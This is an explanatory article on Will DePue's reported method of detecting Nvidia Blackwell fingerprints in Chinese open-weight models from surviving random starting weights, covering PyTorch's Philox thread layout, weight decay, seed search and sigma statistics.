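# Will DePue's November 2026 Finding of Nvidia Blackwell Fingerprints in Chinese Open-Weight Models

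## The report, the chips and the basic terms

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported that six AI models from four Chinese companies carry numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence to export to China. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax, and Ant Group, the payments firm behind the Ling models. All six models came out in or after April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies carry traces of Hopper, Nvidia's previous chip generation. DePue published the finding in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, where he says it does not establish where the chips were, how the companies came to use them, or whether anyone broke an export rule.

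US officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell, but they hadn't published technical evidence. DePue's evidence comes entirely from files the companies put online, so other people can download and examine them.

Outsiders have to infer which chips trained a model because developers seldom name them. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face staff audited the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform as of early May 2026. They searched each model's description page, code repository and any accompanying paper for signs of the training chips, and mostly found little. DeepSeek and Moonshot, however, both named the chip behind some of their earlier models, the Hopper-generation H800.

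### DePue and Unemployment Labs

DePue's best-known earlier work is on Sora, OpenAI's system for generating video from text. He is the fourth of thirteen authors on the technical report that introduced it, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). Analytics India Magazine's profile *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora* (2024) describes a 21-year-old who had left college and joined OpenAI through its residency programme for people from outside the field. He later took a long break from the company and then returned. Telecom Live's *OpenAI engineer who worked on Sora AI model is starting a new team* quotes his announcement that he and two Sora colleagues, Troy Luhman and Eric Luhman, would pursue a high-risk bet with "a small, but significant, chance of leading to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He has since left OpenAI again.

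Much less is on record about Unemployment Labs. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using…* calls it an independent research outfit, and DePue is the only person named as author on the Blackwell report, so no large institution backs the finding. That would matter more if the case rested on confidential sources, because readers would have only the publisher's reputation to judge it by. Here the raw material is public, and DePue's background matters mainly because someone who has worked on large training runs is likely to know how they begin.

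### Weights and their random starting values

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in rectangular blocks called matrices. The model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and a large model often has hundreds of billions in all.

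An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and examine. The release usually leaves out the training data and the logs of the training run, so people who download the model have little record of how it was made. Many developers instead keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. DePue's method requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on those models.

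Training is what gives the weights their useful values. The developer's software shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with what actually came next, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction and goes on to the next batch of text. In the simplest version of the procedure, one step for one weight is

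new weight = old weight − η × g

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weight moves. A full run repeats the step many thousands of times, over trillions of words.

The final value of a weight equals its starting value plus the sum of all the changes that training made to it. Those changes can obscure the starting value, and real training recipes also shrink every weight steadily toward zero, which further reduces the starting value's contribution. But a small trace of it can remain in the published file.

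Before training begins, developers give every weight a starting value, a step called initialization. They use small random numbers, typically drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a spread of perhaps 0.02 or less. The values need to differ because two units in a layer that began with identical weights would compute identical results, receive identical corrections and stay identical for the whole run, so the model would in effect have one unit instead of two. Any other draw from the same curve would have served about as well, so few people would think to look at the starting values again once training is under way.

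Computers usually use a pseudorandom generator for this instead of true randomness. The generator is a fixed recipe whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting number, called the seed. A toy generator might multiply the seed by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder, then repeat these steps on each result. A seed of 7 produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, while a seed of 2 produces 13, 4, 7, 6, 1 and so on. The rule is hard to guess at a glance, but anyone who knows it and the seed can reproduce the sequence exactly, to any length. The rules used in AI software are much harder to guess, but their output is just as repeatable.

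Programmers want that repeatability so that if a run goes wrong, they can restart it from the same weights and look for the fault. The seed is usually a whole number in a settings file, very often something like 42 or 1234, and developers rarely publish it. An investigator who has only the finished weights can still try seeds one by one, generate the starting values each would have produced, and check whether any set matches the remainder in the file.

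DePue's finding depends on how a GPU arranges random numbers in a block of weights. The seed is enough to reproduce the numbers, but reproducing the weights also requires knowing which number went in which position. When a GPU fills the block, that arrangement depends on both the seed and the number of parallel workers that shared the job, and so indirectly on the size of the chip.

### GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell

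A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many small calculations at the same time. Nvidia first designed its GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). They later became the standard equipment for AI, which also needs many calculations done at once. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, wired together and running for weeks or months.

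A GPU consists mostly of copies of one unit, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each SM has its own arithmetic circuits and its own small store of fast memory, and on the chips discussed here it can hold up to 2,048 threads at once. A thread is a single run through a list of instructions. When a GPU fills a block of weights with random numbers, it splits the job among its threads, and each thread fills its own share of the positions. A chip with more SMs can use more threads for the job, and the number it uses is called the thread count.

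The number of SMs on a chip depends on the product as well as the underlying design. Chips this large almost always have a manufacturing flaw, so Nvidia includes spare SMs and switches some off before sale. The full Hopper design has 144 SMs. The H100 SXM, made for Nvidia's large server boards, has 132 working SMs, while the H100 sold as an ordinary plug-in card has 114. DePue therefore specifies the "H100 SXM" when he lists the chips that share a fingerprint.

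| Generation | Data-center chips | SMs per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 148 |
| Blackwell | GB200, GB300 | 152 |

Hopper came first, and its H100 chip powered much of the AI boom that followed ChatGPT. The H200 is the same processor with more and faster memory. The H800 is a version that Nvidia made for China to fit an earlier set of US limits, with slower connections to neighbouring chips. All three have 132 SMs, so a method that measures only the SM count cannot tell them apart. Unemployment Labs relies on the developers' own statements to link particular models to the H800.

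Blackwell is the next generation. A B200 can do a little over twice as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, and 16-bit arithmetic is common in AI training. The B300 is a later version with more memory. In the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia combines Blackwell GPUs with Grace, its own general-purpose processor, and each of these GPUs has four more working SMs than a B200 or B300. The Blackwell name also covers gaming cards, but here it refers only to the four data-center products in the table.

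Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, and Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported one. Chinese buyers have been allowed to buy the weaker H200 since a policy change the US announced in December 2025. China Money Network reports that the conditions include a 25% share of the sales for the US government.

### The chain of inference

DePue's wording shifts between two claims. In the summary, he treats the fingerprint as firm evidence only of how the starting values were generated, and writes that it makes training on Blackwell more likely "without proving" it. But he opens his first main finding by saying that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained", and according to the Tom's Hardware headline, researchers allege outright that the models were trained on Blackwell. The difference is large in practice because filling a model with random numbers is a brief job at the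 very start, while training it takes months and very expensive machinery.

Between a regularity in a downloaded file and a breach of US law there are several such steps, and someone could accept the early ones and reject the later ones without any inconsistency. In order, they are:

1. Pattern in the weights. The published weights of a model still hold a trace of its random starting values, and the trace matches the output of one particular seed far better than luck would explain.

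2. Thread count. The match appears only when the investigator assumes a certain number of parallel workers, so the arrangement of the values gives away how many threads filled the block. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the whole finding rests on this one inferred number.

3. Chip type. Dividing the thread count by 2,048 gives a number of SMs, and 148 or 152 SMs means Blackwell if no other hardware or software setting could have led to the same count. DePue identified one rival explanation, AMD hardware in a special configuration, which is also under US export restrictions. He excluded it for one of the six models and thinks it very unlikely for the other five.

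4. Training hardware. The chip that filled in the starting values also did the months of training that followed. A developer could in principle do the first job on one machine and the second on others, so this step needs some reason to think that the two went together.

5. Route of access. The company got the use of Blackwell chips in some particular way. Smugglers may have brought them into China, or the company may have rented them in a data center abroad and worked over a network, which is known as remote access. The weights look the same in either case.

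6. Legality. That route broke a US rule that was in force at the time. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, says in China Money Network's article that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", which would leave a good deal of remote access within the law. The rules are also moving. Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, reported that the US Commerce Department announced new ones against remote access on 16 November, four days after DePue published and months after most of the six models came out.

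## How a GPU's size shapes a model's starting weights

Most AI developers build and train their models with PyTorch, a free software library. Its source code is public, so anyone can work out how it arranges a model's starting values on a particular chip without owning that chip.

### A separate stream of numbers for each thread

The toy generator in the previous section computes each number from the one before it. This would be slow on a GPU, because hundreds of thousands of threads would have to wait for earlier numbers. On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch instead uses a generator named Philox, which can compute any number in its sequence directly. PyTorch's *DistributionTemplates.h*, the source file that controls how random values fill a block, uses the version of Philox from cuRAND, Nvidia's library of random number generators.

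Philox starts from the seed and a counter, mixes the two over ten rounds of multiplication, and produces four numbers at a time. Adding one to the counter gives four completely different numbers, and going back to the old counter gives the old four again. PyTorch uses one part of the counter for the thread's own number and the other part for how far along its sequence that thread has got. In effect,

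random number = Philox(seed, thread, step)

Each thread therefore has its own stream of numbers, and the seed fixes all the streams in advance. Under seed 42, the third number in thread 5's stream is the same on a gaming card as on a data-center chip. PyTorch converts these numbers into draws from a bell curve and scales them to the spread the developer chose. This changes the size of the values but not their positions.

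The size of the chip affects the starting weights only because a larger chip runs more threads and so draws on more streams.

### The rule for the number of threads

PyTorch launches threads in groups of 256. It first works out how many groups would give every weight in the block a thread of its own, then limits that number to what the chip can hold at once. Each SM on the chips at issue has room for 2,048 threads, or eight groups. For a block of N weights on a chip with S SMs, the rule is

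thread count = 256 × the smaller of (8 × S) and (N ÷ 256, rounded up)

In a large block the first quantity is the smaller one, and the thread count is simply 2,048 × S:

| Chips | SMs × threads per SM | Thread count |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 × 2,048 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 × 2,048 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 × 2,048 | 311,296 |

The rule is much older than the Blackwell chips. It is already in PyTorch 1.8.0, from 2021, and *rng_prims.py*, a file in PyTorch 2.6.0, repeats it in Python. According to a comment in the 1.8.0 code, the programmers chose this way of looping through a block because their tests showed that it made the best use of the GPU's memory bandwidth. The hardware fingerprint is a side effect of this optimization for speed.

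The threads then fill the block in rotation. The first thread writes to the first position, the second thread to the second, and so on until every thread has written once. The first thread then puts its second number in the next free position, and the rotation starts again. Modular, a company that makes programming tools for AI, has written a function that copies this arrangement, and the documentation in Modular's *random_normal* gives the rule compactly. Counting threads, steps and positions from zero, with p for the position and T for the thread count:

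thread = the remainder when p is divided by T

step = the whole-number part of p ÷ T

On a Hopper chip with 132 SMs, dividing position 1,000,000 by 270,336 gives 3 with a remainder of 188,992, so the weight there is the fourth number in thread 188,992's stream. The remainder is 90,688 on a B200 and 66,112 on a GB200, so those chips also use a fourth number, but from different threads.

PyTorch normally stores a matrix row by row. If the matrix has 4,096 columns, one full rotation of the threads on a Hopper chip with 132 SMs covers exactly 66 rows, so each thread writes to every 66th row of a single column. The gap is 74 rows on a B200 or B300 and 76 on a GB200 or GB300. The numbers look equally random in all three cases, and someone who doesn't know the seed would see no stripes or repeats that revealed the spacing.

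### A worked example with twelve weights

Suppose a block has only 12 positions. One chip fills it with 3 threads and another fills it with 4, both using the same seed. The threads are A, B, C and D, and A1 is the first number in A's stream, A2 is the second, and so on.

| Position | 3 threads | 4 threads | Same value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A1 | Yes |
| 2 | B1 | B1 | Yes |
| 3 | C1 | C1 | Yes |
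| 4 | A2 | D1 | No |
| 5 | B2 | A2 | No |
| 6 | C2 | B2 | No |
| 7 | A3 | C2 | No |
| 8 | B3 | D2 | No |
| 9 | C3 | A3 | No |
| 10 | A4 | B3 | No |
| 11 | B4 | C3 | No |
| 12 | C4 | D3 | No |

The two blocks match in the first three positions because the extra thread, D, isn't used until position 4. At that position, the smaller chip returns to A while the larger one uses D. The blocks never match again, because each further rotation puts the larger chip another position behind in each thread's stream.

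Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* summarizes the effect as the right numbers in the wrong positions, which is nearly correct. Nine of the twelve numbers appear in both columns, six of them in different positions. But A4, B4 and C4 appear only with three threads, and D1, D2 and D3 appear only with four.

DePue's report also has a simplified example. As Owen relays it, 48 writers fill a long row of boxes, then 40 writers fill it again, and only 6 percent of the values keep their place. Under the rule above, only the first 40 boxes match, which is 6 percent of a row of roughly 650. The percentage depends on the length of the row.

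The overlap is even smaller in a real matrix. If a Hopper chip and a B200 each fill a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the same seed, only the top 66 rows, or 1.6 percent, match. About 89 percent of the numbers in one matrix also appear in the other, but mostly in different positions. An investigator with the right seed but the wrong chip would therefore see a perfect match in the top rows and nothing better than chance below them.

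This holds for the first matrix that a GPU fills after the developer sets the seed. For the next matrix, PyTorch moves every thread's stream forward so that the numbers in the first aren't repeated. The size of this move also depends on the thread count. Filling the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix uses 62 or 63 numbers from each thread on a Hopper chip, which PyTorch rounds up to 64 because Philox produces them in fours. On the Blackwell chips the figure is 56. The second matrix therefore begins with the 65th number in each stream on Hopper and the 57th on Blackwell, and its two versions differ at every position. To reproduce a matrix from deep inside a model, an investigator needs this starting point as well as the seed and the thread count.

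### Tests on real chips

PyTorch users noticed the effect long before anyone used it to investigate AI companies. In *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, a PyTorch forum user describes drawing a million random numbers from one seed on several Nvidia GPUs, including a 3090, a gaming card, and an A100, the data-center chip that preceded the H100. The 3090 has 82 SMs with room for 1,536 threads each, so the rule gives it 125,952 threads. The user printed the four values around that position. The two before it were the same on both chips, 0.5327 and 0.4037. The next was 0.5954 on the 3090 and 0.4867 on the A100, so the sequences diverge exactly where the rule predicts.

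Another forum thread, *Dropout*, has results from a wider range of cards. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero. The users applied it to a million ones with the same seed and compared the totals. A V100 and a Titan V both gave 1,000,260, while a 1070 gave 998,874 and a 1080 Ti gave 998,836, even though the last two cards belong to the same generation. SM counts explain these results, since the V100 and the Titan V have 80 each, the 1070 has 15 and the 1080 Ti has 28. This support is indirect because dropout isn't initialization, but it is what one would expect if a chip's size matters and its generation doesn't.

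Neither thread involves a Blackwell chip, and labs that had Blackwell chips probably used a later release of PyTorch than 2.6.0. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that DePue reproduced surviving starting values from DeepSeek-V4-Flash by running standard PyTorch on a B300, a Blackwell chip, but not on an H100.

### Chips that share a fingerprint

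The rule depends only on a chip's number of SMs and how many threads each SM can hold. Memory, clock speed and the connections between chips make no difference, so the H100 SXM, H200 and H800 share a fingerprint. The plug-in H100 has 114 SMs and fills a large block with 233,472 threads, so its fingerprint is different.

So a Hopper reading is of little use for checking compliance with the export rules. If a lab trained a model on smuggled H100s but claimed to have used H800s, which were legal to export to China at the time, the weights would look the same as if it had used H800s. For MiniMax-M2.7 and Ling-3.0-flash, Unemployment Labs reports only a Hopper reading, not a specific chip.

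The method also can't tell a B200 from a B300, or a GB200 from a GB300. This ambiguity matters less within Blackwell, because all four chips need a US licence for export to China.

Since the rule multiplies two numbers, a chip with more SMs and room for fewer threads on each could in principle reach the same total as a Blackwell data-center chip. Cards with room for 1,536 threads per SM, such as the 3090, can't, because no whole number of SMs gives the right total. They would need 197⅓ to match a B200 and 202⅔ to match a GB200. AMD's chips are a more serious possibility, which a later section examines.

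### When no fingerprint exists

The limit on threads matters only when a block has more weights than the chip has room for threads. Otherwise, each thread writes just one number, and a larger chip would produce exactly the same block. A 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 weights, fewer than the 270,336 threads on a 132-SM Hopper chip, so it comes out the same on Hopper and Blackwell. A block must have more than 303,104 weights to differ between a B200 and a GB200. A comment in PyTorch's source file describes blocks that need only one number per thread as the common case, but many matrices in today's large language models are far above the limit.

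The fingerprint depends, though, on the size of the piece that one GPU fills at once, and developers often divide a large matrix among many GPUs. If they split a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix evenly across 64 GPUs and each filled its own piece, every piece would have 262,144 weights and the fingerprint would disappear. The limit also explains some confusing advice in *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, where a forum user says that one seed should give consistent numbers on different physical GPUs. The accompanying example draws a single number, and the advice is correct for a block of that size.

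Initialization on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, leaves no GPU fingerprint either. An error message in PyTorch 2.6.0 states that CPUs don't use Philox and that the developers were discussing a version that would. PyTorch's source code does include a CPU version of Philox, but a comment describes it as only for tests. In *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated*, a user sets the seed to 10 and gets −0.6014 as the first number on the CPU and −0.1029 on the GPU. Some programmers deliberately initialize on the CPU and then copy the result to the GPU, so that their experiments start from the same values on any machine. PyTorch's official documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), warns that results may differ between CPUs and GPUs and between platforms, but it doesn't mention thread counts, so a developer could read it without learning that published weights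 might identify a chip.

Other software may use Philox without tying the result to the hardware. According to its documentation, EvoX, a library for evolutionary algorithms, produces identical output on every device for the same inputs. Starting values made that way could still reveal their seed, but not the number of SMs. Software can also deliberately reproduce PyTorch's GPU arrangement, as Modular's function does. The program need not run on the chip whose thread count it uses in the formula.

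Chips other than GPUs don't follow the rule in PyTorch's Nvidia code. The error message about CPUs in version 2.6.0 is a template that PyTorch uses for any device it doesn't treat as an Nvidia GPU (it does treat AMD's GPUs as such). The message is therefore weak evidence about any one product. Another chipmaker's software could use Philox with its own layout, but the result would match Nvidia's arrangement only if the thread count happened to be the same or someone had copied it.

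One Chinese model, LongCat-2.0, may belong in this group. Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips built specifically for AI. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the released weights, which is consistent with Meituan's account, but the fingerprint would also be absent if Meituan had initialized the model on a CPU and then trained it on Nvidia GPUs.

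## How the starting weights were recovered from trained models

A thread count can be detected in a published model only if some trace of the random starting values remains after training. This is possible even though a run has many thousands of steps and each one can change nearly every weight, because an investigator doesn't have to recover any starting value exactly. The published weights only need to match one set of starting values slightly better than any other, since a slight match adds up over millions or billions of weights.

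### What training leaves of a starting value

Most language-model training uses weight decay, the steady shrinking toward zero that the first section mentioned. It changes the formula for one training step to

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × u

where η is again the learning rate, λ sets the strength of the decay, and u is the correction that the training text calls for. Over a whole run this becomes

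final weight = D × starting weight + accumulated corrections

D is the product of all the (1 − ηλ) factors, which is approximately exp(−λ Ση), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates.

Suppose the learning rate averages 0.0002 over 100,000 steps and λ is 0.1. D is e⁻², or about 0.135, so a starting value of 0.02 contributes only 0.0027 to the final weight. If the corrections add up to a typical size of 0.03 and are unrelated to the starting values, the correlation between starting and final weights is about 0.09. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) That is too weak to recover any single starting value, but across a matrix of 16.8 million weights it would be overwhelming evidence that the final weights came from those starting values.

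Detection depends heavily on the training recipe, though. If decay were five times as strong, D would be about 0.000045 and the correlation about 0.00003, too small to detect in the same matrix.

Some weights avoid this problem because training never corrects them. A language model has an embedding table, a matrix with one row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model looks up a token's row when the token occurs in the text, and training corrects only the rows the model looked up. If a token never occurs, its final row is D times its starting row. Every number in the row shrinks by the same proportion, so the pattern remains even when D is tiny.

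In the table that takes text in, the rows for tokens absent from the training data keep their starting values. Models also have a table for scoring possible next tokens, where training changes the rows for absent tokens because it lowers their scores at every step. Some models use one table for both jobs, so those rows don't keep their starting values.

### Untouched rows in the Pythia models

The best demonstration comes from an October 2026 study on a different subject. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo investigated how one model can pick up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. For this they wanted models that had started from different weights. PolyPythia, a public suite of small language models, appeared to include three such variants of Pythia-160M, a model with about 160 million weights.

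Before relying on the labels, they compared each variant's saved weights with the original's. Pythia-160M has 148 blocks of weights, of which 50 start out random and the rest start at fixed values. At step 0, the random blocks differed from the original's by about √2 times their own size, as expected for two unrelated sets of random numbers. At step 1, they were identical to the original's. Something had apparently reset them, and all three variants had begun training from the original's weights, although they were supposed to start from different ones.

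The finished models might still have come from somewhere else, so Tang and colleagues checked the padding rows. These are extra rows, belonging to no token, that developers often add to the embedding table to round its size up to a number that suits the hardware. Pythia-160M has 50,304 rows for a vocabulary of 50,277, which leaves 27 spare. Between step 1 and the end of training at step 143,000, those rows only shrank. The cosine similarity between each final row and its step-1 version was above 0.999999997 in all three models, where 1 means the two rows are exactly proportional.

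Starting values can survive a full training run almost perfectly. In this case, outsiders also learned from them that a model's published description was wrong, which is close to how DePue wants to use them. The mechanism doesn't depend on model size, though a large model needs some untouched rows for it to apply.

In a separate check, Tang and colleagues used the rows of rare but real tokens to compare the order in which models had read their training text. Early in training, the rows of tokens that haven't occurred yet are unchanged, and which tokens those are depends on the order of the text. Two models that read the text in the same order should therefore have the same unchanged rows at each early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). This works only near the start, because most of Pythia's vocabulary occurs in the first batch. In a finished model, probably only padding rows and the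 rows of tokens that the developers reserved but never used keep their exact starting values.

### Fainter traces in the rest of the model

The evidence outside those rows is weaker. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models random inputs. They found that even in an untrained model, certain values in the last hidden layer, the stage just before the model scores the next token, are unusually high on average. Which values are high depends on the seed.

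In February 2026 the group reported a test of whether these favourites survive training. They trained small 12-layer models from the seeds 42, 123, 1000 and 2000 on about 10 billion tokens of web text, in the same order, and compared each with its own untrained version. The p-values, which give the chance of a resemblance at least this strong between unrelated models, ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0006. When the group paired trained models with the untrained version of a different seed, the p-values were between 0.035 and 0.43. None met their threshold of 0.01, so the shared training text hadn't made the models look related.

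*SeedPrints*, a 2026 conference paper on the same fingerprinting method, also describes the traces as weak but detectable throughout training. Converted to the units DePue uses, the p-values from Li and colleagues are roughly 3 to 6 sigma, far below his results. Ten billion tokens is also very little training for a frontier model. The group did test larger models after as many as 500 billion tokens of further training, but those had all started from the finished Llama-2-7B. Those tests are evidence that traces of a trained model persist in models derived from it, not that random starting values survive.

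There is also evidence that training can erase the effects of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers from random weights of different overall sizes. Under the simplest training rule, with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the starting size. It varied by only 4.3 points with Adam, a rule that language-model developers commonly use and that adapts the step for each weight. Adam also brought the weights to a similar overall size regardless of their starting size. Combining a higher learning rate with weight decay made the simple rule's results depend less on the starting size too.

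Language models probably forget in this sense too. But doubling or halving all the weights in a block changes their overall size, not their correlation with a candidate set of starting values, so a search can succeed even after training has erased what Das and colleagues measured. Their experiments don't show how much of the arrangement of individual weights remained.

### Rebuilding the starting weights from a seed

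Surviving traces are useful only if someone can regenerate the starting values to compare them with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) shows that an outside group can do this. The group wanted to repeat the training of a billion-weight model from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. The original developers had released their code but no settings file, so the group reconstructed the settings and used the original seed.

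The new starting weights matched the released ones exactly in all 99 blocks, and a second rerun from the same seed gave the same result. This confirms that the same seed reproduces the same weights, but it doesn't test the hardware fingerprint, because the group worked on H200 chips and didn't compare different thread counts. Unlike DePue, they also knew the seed in advance.

### Why the trace fades from a model's outputs

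The same study found that starting weights had almost no lasting influence on behaviour. Chang and colleagues gave their models identical safety training, measured how often each one complied with about 3,200 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around that training), and correlated the results between models. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only their starting weights and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

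Even the full reruns, which used the same starting weights and data order, correlated with the original and each other at only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for ordinary runs with different seeds. Small irregularities in GPU arithmetic are enough to make two such runs diverge. Copies of a single finished run that differed only in the order of their safety training correlated at 0.985. In a smaller comparison among the group's own reruns, those that shared starting weights correlated more highly by 0.019, but one of the reruns tended to correlate more highly with every model, so the shared weights may not be the reason.

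An earlier experiment on ordinary text is consistent with this. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models from different starting weights on the same text in the same order, then trained classifiers to tell which model had written a passage. A classifier that counted word pieces was right 38.0 percent of the time and a more sophisticated one 39.9 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. In longer runs, checked at six points between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, the models became harder to tell apart as training went on.

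These results are compatible with a strong trace in the weights, because training corrects a model according to its outputs. Training on the same text pushes models toward the same predictions, but not toward the same weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes. A large layer allows an enormous number of these rearrangements. Training can improve the predictions without undoing the random starting arrangement.

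Padding rows are the extreme case. They keep an almost perfect copy of their starting pattern, and they have no effect on the model's output because no text ever uses them. The weights also provide much better information than the model's text, because the right seed gives an exact prediction for every weight, while a text classifier has to learn from samples what distinguishes one model from another.

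### The search for a seed and a thread count

DePue did not know the seed at the start. Unemployment Labs describes recovering traces of the starting values and then searching roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the settings that reproduce them. The layout includes the thread count. For a matrix deep inside a model, it also includes where each thread starts in its stream and any division among several GPUs.

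An investigator tests each combination by correlating the numbers it would have produced with the published weights. A wrong seed gives a correlation very close to zero no matter how near it is to the right one, since seed 41 produces numbers unrelated to those of seed 42. The investigator therefore has to go through the candidates and keep the one with the highest correlation.

Philox can compute the value at any position directly, so the first pass can use a sample of positions, and only promising combinations need a fuller test. The more training changed the starting values, the larger the sample must be. Reaching 8 sigma takes about 64 weights if the starting values are unchanged, but 64 million if their correlation with the trained weights is 0.001. Trillions of attempts are therefore much more practical on padding rows than on heavily trained weights.

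The number of possible seeds also limits the search. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so 6 trillion combinations would be enough to try each one with about 1,400 layouts. But PyTorch accepts 64-bit seeds, which have about 18 quintillion possible values. A search on this scale therefore depends on developers choosing small or familiar numbers, as they usually do. It would almost certainly miss a seed that a lab drew at random from the full 64-bit range.

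The best match from such a search always looks stronger than it is, because the search selects for chance agreement as well as real agreement. The standard remedy is a held-out test, in which the investigator finds the best seed and layout using one part of the model, then tries them unchanged on weights that weren't used in the search. A correct combination should still match wherever enough of the starting values survived, while a lucky one shouldn't.

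Only one combination is now being tested, so the result doesn't need to be corrected for the trillions of earlier attempts. A score of 5 sigma would be strong evidence, since chance would produce one that high only about once in 3.5 million tries. The investigator can also repeat the test with the same seed and the Hopper thread count to see whether the match depends on the chip. Because the weights are public, anyone who has DePue's seeds and layouts can run both tests on parts of the models they choose themselves.

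### What the sigma figures measure

Sigma expresses how far a match lies above what random variation would give. If w stands for the published weights and g for the candidate numbers, drawn from a bell curve with a spread of 1, the score is

sigma = (sum of w × g) ÷ √(sum of w²)

which is approximately r × √n, where r is the correlation and n the number of weights. If the candidate numbers have nothing to do with the weights, this score itself follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. That is true whatever the weights look like. Trained weights are full of structure, which would complicate many statistical tests, but here the randomness comes from the candidate numbers and the calculation needs no assumptions about training.

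A correlation of 0.001 over a billion weights gives a score of about 32 sigma, since √n is about 31,600, even though the starting values account for only one millionth of the variation in the final weights. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.09 over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gives about 370 sigma.

The number of attempts raises the score that a match has to beat:

| Score | Odds of luck reaching it in one try | Lucky matches expected in 6 trillion tries |
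|---|---|---|
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 7.3 sigma | 1 in 7 trillion | about 1 |
| 8 sigma | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 0.004 |
| 20 sigma | less than 1 in 10⁸⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶ |

A score of 5 sigma is enough in a held-out test, but it is not evidence of a match when it comes from the search itself, because the strongest chance match should score higher. Unemployment Labs expects that chance match to reach about 8 sigma. The calculation in this report gives about 7.3, so 8 is a slightly cautious threshold. Chance would produce a score above 8 sigma in only about one such search in 270.

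DePue's results far exceed both figures. The best match for each of the six models scores at least 49 sigma, the highest of these is 1,385, and no test he reports falls below 20. Even if he had tried a trillion times as many combinations, the highest score expected by chance would have risen only to about 10 or 11 sigma, so undercounting the attempts can't explain the matches.

A score depends on how many weights went into the test and how well they survived. About 2,400 perfectly preserved weights would give 49 sigma, and so would a billion weights with a correlation of 0.0015. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, a score of 1,385 requires at least 1.9 million weights. A model that scores 1,385 is therefore not identified with 28 times the certainty of one that scores 49. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their own p-values and stop comparing them once the values are extremely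 small.

### Causes other than luck

These scores rule out coincidence, but testing more weights would not remove a systematic error. For example, if a bug had leaked the published weights into the candidate numbers, the match would be enormous and would grow as more weights were tested. Checking the result with independently written code protects against that kind of error better than a higher sigma does.

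A high score for the seed also doesn't by itself establish the thread count. Hopper and Blackwell chips fill the top rows of the first matrix identically, so both thread counts would score about 520 sigma on those 270,336 weights if the weights had survived perfectly. To identify the chip, the test has to include later positions and measure how far one thread count outscores the others there.

The trace may also be older than the model. A model built from another model's weights inherits whatever remains of the original starting values, so the match identifies the chip that initialized the original model. The mislabelled Pythia variants show that even the people who release a model can be wrong about where its weights came from. If other hardware or software had filled the matrices in the same order as a Blackwell chip, sigma would have been the same.

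## Whether the recovered pattern can only mean Blackwell

DePue's search gave a thread count of 303,104 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, and 311,296 for the other four models. To get from these numbers to Blackwell, he needs three premises:

1. The thread count is right.
2. The software gave each processing unit 2,048 threads, so the chip had 148 or 152 units.
3. No other chip or setting that a lab might have used would produce the same count.

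DePue can test the first two on models and chips he already knows about. The third is harder to establish because it covers every other chip and setting, which he has to check for exceptions one at a time.

### Models whose developers named their hardware

Developers have said publicly which hardware they used for 24 models. Unemployment Labs reports that its readings agree with all of these statements.

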